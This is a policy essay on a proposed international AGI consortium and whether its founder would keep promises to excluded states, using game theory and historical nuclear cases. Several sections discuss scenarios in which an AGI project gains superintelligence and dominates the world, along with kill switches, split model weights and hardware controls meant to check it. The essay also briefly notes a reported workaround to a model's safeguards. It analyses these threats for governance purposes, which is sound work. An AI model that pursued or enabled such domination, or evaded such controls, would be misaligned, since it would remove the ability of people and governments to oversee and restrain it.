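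A constant delay can also leave a rival further behind if AI speeds up research. Suppose the founder's capabilities, on some measure, double every eight months. A rival eight months behind is half as capable. If the founder's capabilities instead double every two months, the same delay leaves the rival one-sixteenth as capable.

The supply of new open-weight models would also depend on the consortium's limits on outside training. If China joined, as Forethought hopes, its companies would presumably have to stop publishing their own new frontier models. Excluded states would keep the models they had already downloaded, but these would become outdated, and the states would still need chips to run them.

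### If AGI makes foreign inputs less necessary

Excluded states' leverage could shrink quickly once the project succeeded. Withholding skilled workers would probably become ineffective first, since AGI, as Forethought defines it, could do their work more cheaply. Withholding foreign customers might matter less too, if the founder could earn enough at home or fund further development by taxing a fast-growing economy.

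Physical inputs would take longer to replace. AGI might design a better magnet without rare earths or a simpler lithography machine within weeks, but people or robots would still have to build the factory and get it working. A successful project might also need far more chips, metals and electricity than before. For a few years, Congo's copper or the Gulf's energy could become more valuable while Indian programmers and Brazilian customers became less so. How long that lasted would depend on how quickly AI could speed up mining and construction, which is much harder to predict than its effect on software.

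A state with something to withhold also has to judge when to make the threat. The founder needs more from others before AGI is built, but may not believe that AGI is close enough to justify concessions. Once AGI exists, the stakes will be obvious, but many of the threats will have lost their force. The best moment may be shortly before the largest training runs, when the founder is short of chips and electricity and afraid of falling behind a rival. Few excluded governments would know when that was, because the information would be held inside the project.

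## Will the founder keep its promises once it controls the technology?

Excluded states would do most of their part before AGI exists, by giving up their own frontier projects and following the safety rules. The founder would do most of its part afterwards, when it owes them profits, model access and protection but may need them much less. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would gain from a deal, but one will later have the power and a reason to break it, and cannot convince the other today that it won't.

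### Promises made before a shift in power

James Fearon gave the standard account of this problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose a country is growing stronger than its neighbour. It could promise not to use its future strength to demand more, and if it kept that promise, both would be better off than if they fought. But nothing would force it to keep the promise once it was stronger, so the neighbour may prefer to fight while it still can. This can happen even if neither government misjudges the other. Fearon later applied the argument to the 1991 conflict in Croatia. The new government could offer its Serb minority generous terms, but the Serbs had reason to expect worse terms once it had built up an army and a police force.

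Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showed that the size and speed of a shift in power matter. The rising side can compensate the other step by step if power shifts slowly, but it may be unable to hand over enough in time if the shift is fast. Suppose excluded states could win concessions worth 40 by obstructing the project now. After AGI, the founder would give them only 5, whatever it had promised, and it can transfer at most 20 beforehand. The most it can credibly offer is 25, so they obstruct, even if the founder sincerely wants to give them 45 over time.

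Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson found the same problem between rich and poor in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). Nineteenth-century European elites who feared revolution could promise to redistribute income, but they could stop once the unrest died down. Giving more people the vote was more believable than a promise because it changed who would make future decisions.

The best theoretical argument for asking for a vote rather than a benefit guarantee is that a state with enough votes could defend its share each year without relying on the founder's goodwill. But a vote on the consortium's board gives a state that power only if the board really controls the models. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, elites can reverse democracy through a coup, and a founder with the data centres on its soil might similarly take control from the board.

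Their theory also allows for promises that hold without votes. They suggest that in Germany, where the socialist movement was strong and well organised, the threat of revolution was lasting enough to make a promise of welfare believable without a real transfer of power. Similarly, the founder's guarantee of benefits could hold if the excluded states' leverage lasted.

### When breaking a promise pays

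A simple repeated game makes the condition exact. The founder gains g once if it breaks its promise, but it then loses cooperation worth v in every later year. Its discount factor, δ, is the value it places today on a benefit of 1 next year. The promise holds as long as

δv / (1 − δ) ≥ g.

With a discount factor of 0.9, future cooperation worth 10 a year has a total present value of 90 (9 for next year, 8.1 for the year after, and so on). If breaking its promise would gain the founder 50 but end this cooperation, the founder keeps the promise. If AGI cuts the value of cooperation to 3 a year, the total falls to 27 and the founder breaks it. The founder switches at about 5.6 a year, a fall of about 45%, so it could break its promise even while other countries are still useful to it.

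| Situation | Value of future cooperation | Gain from breaking the promise | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI, cooperation worth 10 a year | 90 | 50 | Yes |
| The same, but others forgive a breach after five years | 37 | 50 | No |
| After AGI, cooperation worth 3 a year | 27 | 50 | No |
| After AGI, but a breach also costs 3 a year in trade and alliances | 54 | 50 | Yes |
| After AGI, but breaking the promise gains less | 27 | 20 | Yes |

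The discount factor also matters. A president who expects to leave office soon may care less about the distant future. With a discount factor of 0.8, cooperation worth 10 a year is worth only 40 in total.

The promise can also fail before AGI arrives. If everyone expects cooperation to end when AGI arrives, and the chance of that is 10% a year, the founder has less future cooperation to lose. Its total value falls from 90 to about 43, so the founder already does better by breaking its promise. With these numbers, the promise fails once the yearly chance of AGI exceeds about 7%. A founder that believes AGI is close may therefore be unreliable even while it still needs other countries.

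A good objection is that AGI would change what the founder gains by breaking its promises as well as what it gains by cooperating. If AGI made the founder enormously rich, it might hardly miss a tenth of the profits, and might hand them over for even a little goodwill. But AGI could also give the founder new and easier ways to interfere in other countries, so it would give up more by keeping the sovereignty pledge. Excluded states may therefore have better reason to trust the promise to share profits than the pledge to respect their sovereignty.

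### What could keep cooperation valuable

Reputation helps hold the founder to its promise if governments unharmed by a breach also respond to it. In the table, the founder still keeps its promise after AGI if breaking it would mean losing another 3 a year in trade and alliances. But in the original example, other governments would have to withhold cooperation for eight years before the founder lost more than the 50 it gained from the breach. If AGI also made the founder less dependent on trade and alliances, a damaged reputation would hurt it less.

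A country's own legislature or courts may be able to make its government keep promises that foreigners cannot enforce. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that the English Crown could borrow much more after the revolution of 1688 because Parliament could stop it from cheating its lenders. This worked because people who stood to gain from repayment had influence in Parliament. Excluded states have no members in the US Congress, and American voters might reward a president who kept valuable technology at home.

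American courts have been reluctant to stop a president from leaving a treaty. President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan without the Senate's approval, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge from members of Congress.

The third source of lasting value is the founder's dependence on other countries. The founder has the strongest reason to keep its promises to countries that still supply something it needs, and under Forethought's plan most of those countries would be its partners.

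### The order that cut off two models

The closest case so far to a founder withdrawing AGI came in June 2026, when the US government cut off foreigners' access to two of the most advanced AI models. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was available only to selected partners for cyber defence.

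On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

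Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the order that there was an unacceptable risk of the models reaching military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, Freifeld reported for Reuters. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, which Amazon researchers had found. Anthropic said this workaround exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find, but the company had a commercial interest in playing down the danger.

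On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, which Anthropic described as US organisations, and their foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos. On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls and said his department had worked closely with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order, but foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos.

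### Allies had no better access than rivals

The order made no exception for countries that share intelligence with the United States or have defence pacts with it, as an article carried by the Grenada Chronicle noted. Canada, Britain and Australia, which would be founders under Forethought's plan, lost access to the models, as did China. At the G7 summit five days later, leaders discussed a "trusted partners" arrangement to get around the order, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026).

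Nothing in the public record shows that foreign pressure ended the ban. Anthropic had trained a new safety filter and promised the US government earlier access to future models, more information about misuse and computing power for its research. It made these concessions to Washington, not to the foreign governments whose citizens had lost access. Competition may have helped end the ban. In ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, one security executive said that China's progress meant the United States could not keep the models restricted for long. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment was more doubtful, saying in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) that no other country was close enough in data centres or chip production to give the Trump administration second thoughts.

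The order did reduce trust in the United States somewhat. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, said it undermined the government's own programme for exporting American AI (Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026)). Kerry (2026) made a similar argument in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*. The European Commission said such measures must not discriminate against partners and called for more European technology, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

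European governments nevertheless went on cooperating. In late June the EU and several of its members joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure minerals and AI supply chains, even as Washington restricted their access to the best models (Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026)). They had good reasons to join, but in the game's terms they did not withhold cooperation. A founder might conclude that it would lose little by cutting allies off for a few weeks.

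### Who could object in the United States?

American law offered a possible remedy, mainly to people with a presence in the country. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm says the Commerce Department said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that someone who sends a prompt never sees the model's weights or code, and finds the order's legal basis uncertain. The government withdrew the controls a week after the lawsuit began.

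Six days after the order, a congressional letter to Lutnick called it a significant new use of export controls that raised important questions for American AI (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). One department was therefore able to cut off foreign users before any other agency had formally examined its reasons.

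Foreign users were lucky that an American company, American customers and American security experts wanted the same thing they did. If the founder withheld a model from Kenya while Americans kept access to it, few people in the United States would have a reason to sue.

### Why the June order was not a broken treaty

No treaty had promised other countries access to Fable or Mythos, so the order broke no such promise. It also cut off Americans in practice and lasted less than three weeks, and its stated security reason might have been sincere. The government might be more careful with treaty partners than it was with a company's customers.

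But a treaty might not have prevented the order. The United States would probably insist on an exception for national security, and could then cut off access without admitting a breach. Forethought's draft treaty guarantees non-members access only to models the project has chosen to open up, so the founder could close a model on similar grounds and claim to have kept its word.

The order did less harm than a consortium could, because users could switch to Anthropic's older models or to OpenAI's, which were nearly as good for many purposes. If the consortium were the only lawful developer of frontier AI, a country that lost access would have no comparable model to switch to.

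Britain had a similar experience that autumn. Its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the June launch, but by 25 September, reports said the institute would not get to test new OpenAI and Anthropic models (Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The US government had reportedly asked companies not to share models with the institute before release. Washington had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Britain regained access, but Washington made the decision both times.

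### American fuel for Tarapur

Nuclear fuel is a better test because governments signed binding agreements to supply it. In 1963 the United States promised to sell India all the enriched uranium needed to run two American-built reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay. The agreement was to last 30 years. In return, India agreed to allow safeguards on the reactors and to run them on no other enriched fuel. It therefore gave up the right to find a second supplier, much as a state in good standing would give up its own frontier AI.

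In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a different reactor, which Canada had supplied, and India argued that the test was peaceful and had nothing to do with Tarapur. Many in Washington thought that India had abused foreign help. American fuel shipments became slower and more contested, and in 1978 Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. After a transition period, the law barred fuel exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear plants to international inspection. India refused to accept this condition, which was not in the 1963 agreement.

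The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected two Indian fuel applications in May 1980. President Carter overruled it a month later with Executive Order 12218. Congress could block the sale only if both chambers voted to do so. The House voted 298 to 98 to block it, but the Senate voted 48 to 46 to let it go ahead. India received some of the fuel. In 1982 the two governments settled the dispute by letting France take over the supply for the rest of the agreement.

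The 1963 agreement seems to have given India no outside court or arbitrator that could order the United States to deliver fuel. If the United States broke the agreement, India's practical remedy was to treat itself as released from its own obligations. It held years of used American fuel, from which it could have extracted plutonium. Carter told Congress in June 1980 that refusing further fuel exports might let India claim it was free to reprocess the used fuel. He also wanted good relations with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

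India's cooperation therefore remained valuable to Washington. The United States delivered much of what it had promised, though late, and France supplied fuel in place of the rest. A country that had relied on an AGI consortium's API would have much less to bargain with. It would lose the use of the model as soon as the consortium cut off access, whereas a reactor keeps producing electricity from the fuel already in it after deliveries stop.

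The Tarapur case also shows that not every broken promise comes from greed. Many members of Congress sincerely wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and they had reason to think India's test made that harder. An AGI founder could have equally serious reasons to add safety conditions after a deal. The effect on the country waiting for delivery would be similar whatever the founder's motive.

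### Iran's stake in Eurodif

Eurodif was a French-led consortium for enriching uranium, founded in 1973 with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden. Sweden soon left, and in 1975 Iran took over Sweden's 10% stake through a joint company with France. The shah's government also lent France's atomic energy commission $1 billion to help build the plant at Tricastin. In return, Iran expected repayment with interest and the right to buy a tenth of the enriched uranium.

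The plant began production in 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution. Iran's new leaders cancelled much of the nuclear programme and stopped paying for the enrichment they had ordered. Eurodif claimed compensation, and France did not repay the loan. Iran later sought enriched uranium from the consortium but did not receive any. Both France and Iran had broken their commitments.

A legal remedy existed, but the French side used it first. The contracts provided for arbitration, and in October 1979 Eurodif obtained a Paris court order freezing the money that France's atomic energy commission owed Iran. An appeal court lifted the freeze, but on 14 March 1984 France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, overturned that decision. It held that a foreign state's immunity does not always protect assets tied to the commercial deal in dispute. The ruling may well have been right in law, but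 it let France hold Iran's money while French courts dealt with the claims against Iran.

France began to repay the loan in November 1986, while negotiating over French hostages held in Lebanon by groups close to Iran. A settlement in December 1991 brought total repayments to about $1.6 billion. Because of inflation since 1975, that sum probably bought less than the original loan had. Iran kept its indirect stake in Eurodif, but accounts differ over whether it also kept the right to buy uranium.

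The Eurodif case suggests that ownership can protect a state's money better than its access to technology. Iran got its loan back after a long dispute, but it never received any fuel through its shares. Forethought's reserve would give excluded states a similar stake, and the profits would pass through a project that the founder controls. Those states should be wary of treating the stake as secure access to AI.

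India had one advantage over Iran because it held American fuel that the United States cared about, while France held Iran's money. Both disputes ended in negotiated settlements rather than court-ordered deliveries. Both countries had more to bargain with than most excluded states. India was a large country whose friendship Washington wanted, and Iran was a major oil producer whose allies were holding French citizens.

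### Could the first AGI developer outgrow all outside pressure?

In the nuclear cases, the supplier remained vulnerable to its customers' responses. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) considers a future in which that is no longer true. In this scenario, the first project to build AGI decides what values and instructions the AI will follow, so the project's board controls the AI and the systems it goes on to build. AGI then speeds up AI research so much that it soon leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Unless others quickly stop the project, it gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world.

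They suggest that such a project might automate over 99% of the economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. It would then be a world government in practice. It could choose to share power, but nobody could force it to. In the game's terms, the value of other countries' cooperation would fall close to zero, and only the founder's values would protect those countries.

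MacAskill and Hadshar present this as speculative and say it depends on how fast AI progresses, how long that progress lasts, and how far the project can advance without relying on outsiders. They argue that the evidence does not rule out a very fast and concentrated advance, but that nobody knows how likely one is. They also list milder scenarios in which competitors soon catch up or real-world effects take time.

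If one country led AGI development alone, others might restrain it by threatening war or withholding parts for chipmaking. MacAskill and Hadshar think such pressure is less likely to work against a consortium, which would have greater military strength, fewer potential enemies and perhaps the whole chip supply chain inside it. A consortium meant to prevent a dictatorship would therefore also weaken outside pressure.

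They still prefer a consortium, because several governments could stop one of them from turning it into a dictatorship. In their simplified model, each leader has a 20% chance of wanting to do so. If four leaders had to agree, the chance that all of them would want it is 0.16%, provided their motives are independent. But this protects excluded states only against a danger that also threatens the founders.

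MacAskill and Hadshar also want excluded states to receive large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, partly so that they are not driven to attack the project. Such assurances would be hard to give in their scenario, because nobody could stop the project from breaking them later. They favour temporary rules and a later renegotiation, partly because advanced AI could help people design better institutions, but that is a good reason to delay only if the founder keeps its promises.

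### Reasons for doubting that one project could dominate

The strongest doubt is about how quickly an AI could improve itself. AI research requires experiments as well as ideas, and experiments take time on scarce chips. If experiments take half of a project's time and AI makes everything else instant, the project finishes only twice as fast. AI might also design better experiments and use chips more efficiently, so the limit is not fixed. But a million AI researchers could still spend much of their time waiting to use the same data centres.

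The founder might also depend on outside suppliers of chips, metals and energy for years after building a superintelligent system. To dominate, it would have to stay ahead and keep its secrets throughout.

Other states would also have time to respond if they saw what was happening. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that rivals would sabotage a project that threatened to dominate them, first with cyber attacks and then, if necessary, by striking its data centres. Russia and China also have nuclear weapons, and a founder could not safely ignore that threat unless it was very sure it could disable them all. These are real but dangerous limits on domination. Most excluded states could not impose them and might suffer badly if another state did.

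A technological lead does not automatically give a government control over everyone else. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test in August 1949, yet it could not make the Soviet Union leave eastern Europe or accept American plans for controlling atomic energy. It had few bombs at first, and its leaders did not want another war. An AGI system could do far more than a bomb, including much that falls short of war, so the comparison may understate the danger.

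The founder's own institutions could also slow it down. Engineers might refuse to help, a court might intervene, or voters might choose a different president. These checks would weaken if AI systems that obeyed a few people at the top could do the work of reluctant officials and soldiers.

The case against rapid world domination by one project seems stronger the more progress depends on chips and factories rather than on software alone, but nobody has settled how much it depends on each. Even if the sceptics of rapid domination are right, excluded states could still lose most of what the founder promised them. In the worked example, the promise failed once cooperation was worth less than about 5.6 a year, well before it became worthless. A founder could also depend on Dutch machines and fear Chinese missiles for decades, yet see no advantage in keeping its promises to states without such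 leverage, such as Bolivia.

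## Can the guarantees be made hard to break?

Even a founder with little reason to keep its promises might keep them if breaking them were difficult or damaging to itself. Several proposals try to make it so with devices such as switches, deposits, shares and threats of destruction. How much each one helps an excluded state depends on who holds it, what it can stop or compel, and whether it would still work after the founder turned against the agreement.

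### If the United States seized the data centres on its soil

Forethought worries that the United States might take full control of the data centres once AGI exists. Its plan would therefore put half of the project's computing power in other founding countries, and give the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

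The draft treaty contains only the first of these safeguards, and the wording is loose. It puts half of the computing power on American soil and half on the territory of "a Founding Member country or countries". The United States is a founding member, so it could argue that this wording allows all of the computing power to be in America.

Suppose AGI exists and an American president orders officials to take over the data centres in the United States. If the other founders' switches work by sending a signal to stop, the officials can cut the cable before any signal arrives. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) describes a safer type of switch, in which the machines run only while they keep receiving permission. Each country in a group holds a cryptographic key and regularly sends a signed message. The data centres stop if too few messages arrive, so cutting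 the cable would also stop them. If the eight other founders held keys and the data centres needed at least three messages, any six of the eight could halt them by sending nothing.

The United States could also turn off the data centres abroad, because Forethought's proposal gives every founding member access to a switch. The table divides the project's computing power into 100 units, 50 on each side, and shows how many each side could still use after the seizure.

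| | American switch works abroad | Other founders have disabled it |
|---|---|---|
| Other founders' switches work in the United States | United States 0, others 0 | United States 0, others 50 |
| The United States has disabled them | United States 50, others 0 | United States 50, others 50 |

Each side does better if it has disabled the switches on its own territory, whatever the other side has done. Both therefore have a reason to tamper with the switches early and to suspect the other of doing so. The founders could avoid half of this problem by not giving the United States a switch over the data centres abroad. But the United States would then be the only founder whose machines others could stop, and it might refuse to sign.

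Splitting the weights favours the other founders in principle. The United States would hold one part and need five more, while the other eight would have enough parts without it. But a model has to be decrypted to run, so if the American data centres were serving customers, their chips would hold working copies. Extracting a copy might be difficult, but American officials would have physical access to the machines, and perhaps an AGI to help. The American company that built the model would also know how to train another. If the original training run took four months on all the project's machines, repeating it on half of them would take about eight.

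The president could also use chips outside the project, since the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity. Members promise not to train frontier models outside the project, but a president who had just seized the data centres would probably break that promise. Forethought's safeguards could not rule out a takeover, but they might delay one by weeks or months, which would give courts, voters and allies time to respond.

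Building abroad can also be slow. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay would cost a typical 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. Germany, one of the founders in Forethought's proposal, had the longest building times of the countries Carnegie ranked. A government afraid of losing a race to AGI would be tempted to move the foreign half of the project home.

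### Stopping a model does not share it

Suppose the founder cuts off Kenya's access to the consortium's model, and Canada can stop the data centres by itself. If Canada stopped them on Kenya's behalf, Canadians would lose the model too, and Kenya still would not have it. Threatening to stop them might be enough if Washington believed the threat. But if access was worth $200 million a year to Kenya and $50 billion a year to Canada, nobody would expect Canada to carry out the threat.

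A kill switch is more useful against dangers that its holders would give up AGI to prevent, such as an attempt to set up a dictatorship. It could protect excluded states in that case, because a founder using AI to violate their sovereignty would need to keep the AI running. Kill switches therefore support the sovereignty pledge more than they support promises of profits or access.

The other founders could use their parts of the weights more selectively. Four of them could refuse to decrypt each new model until the United States had delivered what it owed to outsiders under the agreement. This would destroy nothing, but it would delay the new model for the four countries too, so they would probably refuse only if they cared a good deal about outsiders such as Kenya.

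In Forethought's plan, excluded states hold no switch and no part of the weights, so they depend on the other founders to act for them. Bostrom's scheme does not limit keys to founders. Suppose four regional groups of excluded states held keys alongside the eight partners, and any five keyholders could halt the data centres. The four groups would then need only one founder on their side. The United States could reasonably object that a quarrel over fishing or farm tariffs might shut down the project.

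### Is the hardware ready?

Shared control requires chips that keep enforcing the rules even when their holders attack them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds such controls feasible in principle, but many exist only as concepts or early designs, and far fewer are ready to use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes equipping AI chips with a mechanism that would act as a trusted third party between governments. The design would be public so that every government could inspect it.

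*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines an allied agreement on chips that would begin with a registry and a way to track each chip from owner to owner. Control by several parties would come only in the later stages. In 2026 the think tank IFP was still recommending that a US government centre and the industry form a consortium to prototype verification technology, which would let countries check how others use their chips.

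*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that adoption is a bigger obstacle than feasibility, because companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would have to build the controls into their chips. Other countries may also distrust the controls. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, so the United States, which the controls are supposed to restrain, would have the best opportunity to influence their design. A public blueprint would help only if foreign inspectors could check that the finished chips matched it.

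The other founders also could not rely on cutting off the supply of new chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that shared export controls are hard to make robust against a country that later decides to break the agreement.

### Paying in advance

Excluded states could avoid much of this difficulty if they received their benefits before AGI arrived. In the earlier example of a sudden shift in power, they could win concessions worth 40 by obstructing the project. If the founder could give them benefits worth more than 40 in advance, instead of at most 20, they would do better by cooperating, even if they received nothing afterwards.

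The founder could not provide an AGI's services before the AGI existed. It could offer money, power stations, training or the weights of existing models, which it could not take back once other countries had copies. But these might be worth much less than what the excluded states hoped to receive later. Suppose the project gave 150 excluded states $10 billion in advance, equal to 1% of the cost of its $1 trillion training run. Each would get about $67 million. If their reserved 10% of the equity might later bring in $500 billion a year, even a 3% chance of collecting one year's profits would be worth $15 billion, more than the advance payment.

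An advance payment is therefore a good addition to a share of the profits but a poor substitute for one. It also carries a risk for the founder, because a government that had already been paid in full could ignore the safety rules. Annual instalments would limit this risk, but they would also let the founder stop paying as soon as AGI arrived, so they would protect the founder better than the excluded states.

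### Data centres in excluded countries

Bostrom points out that governments with data centres on their territory might be able to seize them, as a last resort, if the United States broke the agreement. Forethought's plan places all the project's data centres in founding countries, so no excluded state could do this. There would be a commercial case for building in some excluded states. The Carnegie Endowment ranks the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) as the most competitive places to build, and estimates that a one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

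Whoever seized a data centre could use it to run open-weight models for hospitals, schools and government offices, but would need the decrypted weights to run the consortium's best model, and new chips within a few years. American officials also have influence over such sites from the start. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how the Gulf agreements combine local money with American technology. These agreements developed under export rules that include a scheme for approving operators in advance and holding them to strict conditions.

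On-chip controls could make seizing a data centre pointless if its chips need regular permission from abroad to run. But the same mechanism that lets Canada stop a data centre in Virginia could let Washington stop one in Ghana. An excluded state would want either chips that nobody abroad could switch off or one of the keys needed to grant permission. The founder would have security reasons to refuse chips without a foreign off switch, since thieves or a hostile government might take them, so a key is the more realistic demand.

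### The uranium store in Kazakhstan

A neutral body could hold a reserve for countries whose supply the founder had cut off. Ho and colleagues mention the nuclear fuel bank of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a possible inspiration for their Frontier AI Collaborative. The IAEA's board approved the bank in 2010 to reassure countries that a political dispute would not leave their reactors without fuel. Donors gave about $150 million, a third of it from an American charity, the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The bank opened in Kazakhstan in 2017 and received its uranium from French and Kazakh companies in 2019. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to run a large reactor for about three years.

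The IAEA owns the uranium in its fuel bank, so the original suppliers cannot recall it. A country can buy some if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply and it cannot get fuel elsewhere. The country must accept inspections of all its nuclear material, and the agency must have no unresolved concerns about its compliance. The agency's director general applies these conditions, so the buyer does not need a new board vote. This protects a small country better than a board seat it would have to use at the height of a dispute.

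The bank would not have helped India in the Tarapur dispute, because India refused to open all its nuclear plants to inspection. The bank also does not supply finished fuel. A company has to turn the uranium into fuel rods that fit the reactor, and that company may be based in the country that cut off the supply. No government appears to have drawn on the bank so far, so nobody knows how well it would work in a real dispute.

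An AI version would need to keep the weights of a recent model, and enough chips to run it, in a country outside the founding group. A state in good standing that had lost access for political reasons could then use the model through the neutral body. Unlike a kill switch, this would give that state access to a model without requiring another founder to give up its own access.

A store of models would lose value much faster than a store of uranium. The founder could break its promise by not depositing the next model. If the founder's capabilities doubled every eight months, as in the earlier example, the stored model would be one-eighth as capable as the founder's newest after two years. It might still be good enough to run a tax office or help a doctor, but it would offer little protection against the founder's latest cyber weapons.

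The founder would also take a bigger risk than the uranium suppliers did, because a thief could make unlimited copies of stolen weights but not of stolen uranium. The United States might agree to deposit only weaker models, or insist on a switch to disable them remotely. That switch would let it cut off the store's customers during a dispute, which is when they would need the store.

### A tribunal with money behind it

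Excluded states could also ask for arbitration outside the United States, with assets available to pay them if they won. When the United States and Iran settled the hostage crisis in January 1981, they agreed to set up an arbitral tribunal in The Hague and put $1 billion of Iranian money that Washington had frozen into an account at a Dutch bank. The account paid Americans who won claims against Iran, and Iran had to refill it whenever it fell below $500 million.

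Americans have won more than $2.5 billion through the tribunal. Iran had no similar account for its own claims, so it had to rely on the United States to pay. One of its largest claims, over money that the shah's government had paid for American weapons, ended in a $1.7 billion settlement in January 2016, 35 years after the tribunal was created. In 2000 the tribunal found that Iran had failed to refill the account for American claims as promised, although by then the tribunal had settled most of the private claims.

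The United States could insist on the account because it already controlled Iran's money. Excluded states control no comparable American assets, so the founder would have to provide a deposit voluntarily while it still needed their cooperation. In the earlier repeated game, the founder gained 50 by breaking its promise after AGI and lost future cooperation worth only 27. If it also stood to lose a deposit worth 25, it would lose 52 in total and do better to keep the promise.

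The deposit would have to be held where the founder couldn't seize or freeze it. Euros or gold in a neutral country would be safer than dollars, because the United States can freeze payments that pass through its banks. The treaty would also have to let the arbitrators decide whether the founder had really acted for national security reasons. Otherwise the founder could avoid every case by claiming a national security exception.

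Arbitration would probably work best for the profit share, because the debt is a sum of money. If a country lost access to the only advanced model in the world, a money award might not buy a replacement. And if AGI made breaking the promise worth 500 instead of 50, a deposit of 25 would do almost nothing to deter it.

### Shares in an AGI company

Bostrom's "open global investment" model would rely on ordinary company law instead of a new treaty organisation. One or more companies, probably American, would develop AGI and sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. The US government would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom would like these promises written into laws and treaties, and he would place some data centres and model weights abroad to make seizure harder.

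He argues that this could happen faster than a treaty because it needs few new institutions. In June 2025, investors around the world could already buy shares in AI developers such as Alphabet and Meta, and American courts were accustomed to protecting shareholders. An excluded state would own its shares directly and would not have to stay in good standing to keep them.

A state's votes might count for little, however. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote each, a second class carries ten and a third carries 1,000. Everyone might be able to buy the first class, while the third could go to key parties as founder shares. A pension fund with a million ordinary shares would then have as many votes as a founder with a thousand shares of the third class. Forethought's weighted voting would at least tie a state's votes to its stake.

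Bostrom admits that people in poorer countries would have very little influence under his model, but he compares it with what he sees as a realistic alternative, a project owned equally by all Americans and by nobody else. On the Gini index, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person owns everything, he puts global share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92 and the American project at about 0.96. The difference favours his model, but most people in poor countries would own almost nothing in either case. Governments and charities could buy shares for them, although Forethought's plan would give their countries a stake for free.

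The model's main protection is that powerful Americans would also own shares and would oppose a government seizure. This would work well if the government tried to take the whole company, but badly if it took only the foreign-owned shares. If foreigners held 30% of the shares and the United States cancelled them, every remaining stake would grow by about 43%, so American shareholders would have a financial reason to support the decision. Other countries could retaliate against American property abroad, which would be a deterrent if Americans owned enough of it and the host governments acted together.

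The United States could deprive other countries of the technology without interfering with their shares. Bostrom accepts that the host government would keep the power to block products and restrict their sale abroad, as Washington did in June 2026. A foreign shareholder might therefore keep receiving dividends from a model it could not use. This could be a good deal for a country that mainly wanted money, provided there were still profits after the export ban and American taxes.

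### The ability to destroy each other's data centres

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2040*, which proposes a system based on mutual threats. Under its "Plan A", the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race and delay superintelligence until 2040. They would make AI research public, let companies in many countries catch up, and accept "mutually assured compute destruction".

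Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, explained the last part in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Computing power would keep growing during the delay, so if the deal collapsed, a new race would be much faster than the one it had prevented. The plan would therefore give each side a way to destroy the other's new data centres. The chips could require regular codes from the rival country. The United States could also build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, while China built its own in Canada. If one side tried to seize the other's data centres, the staff would presumably destroy their chips first.

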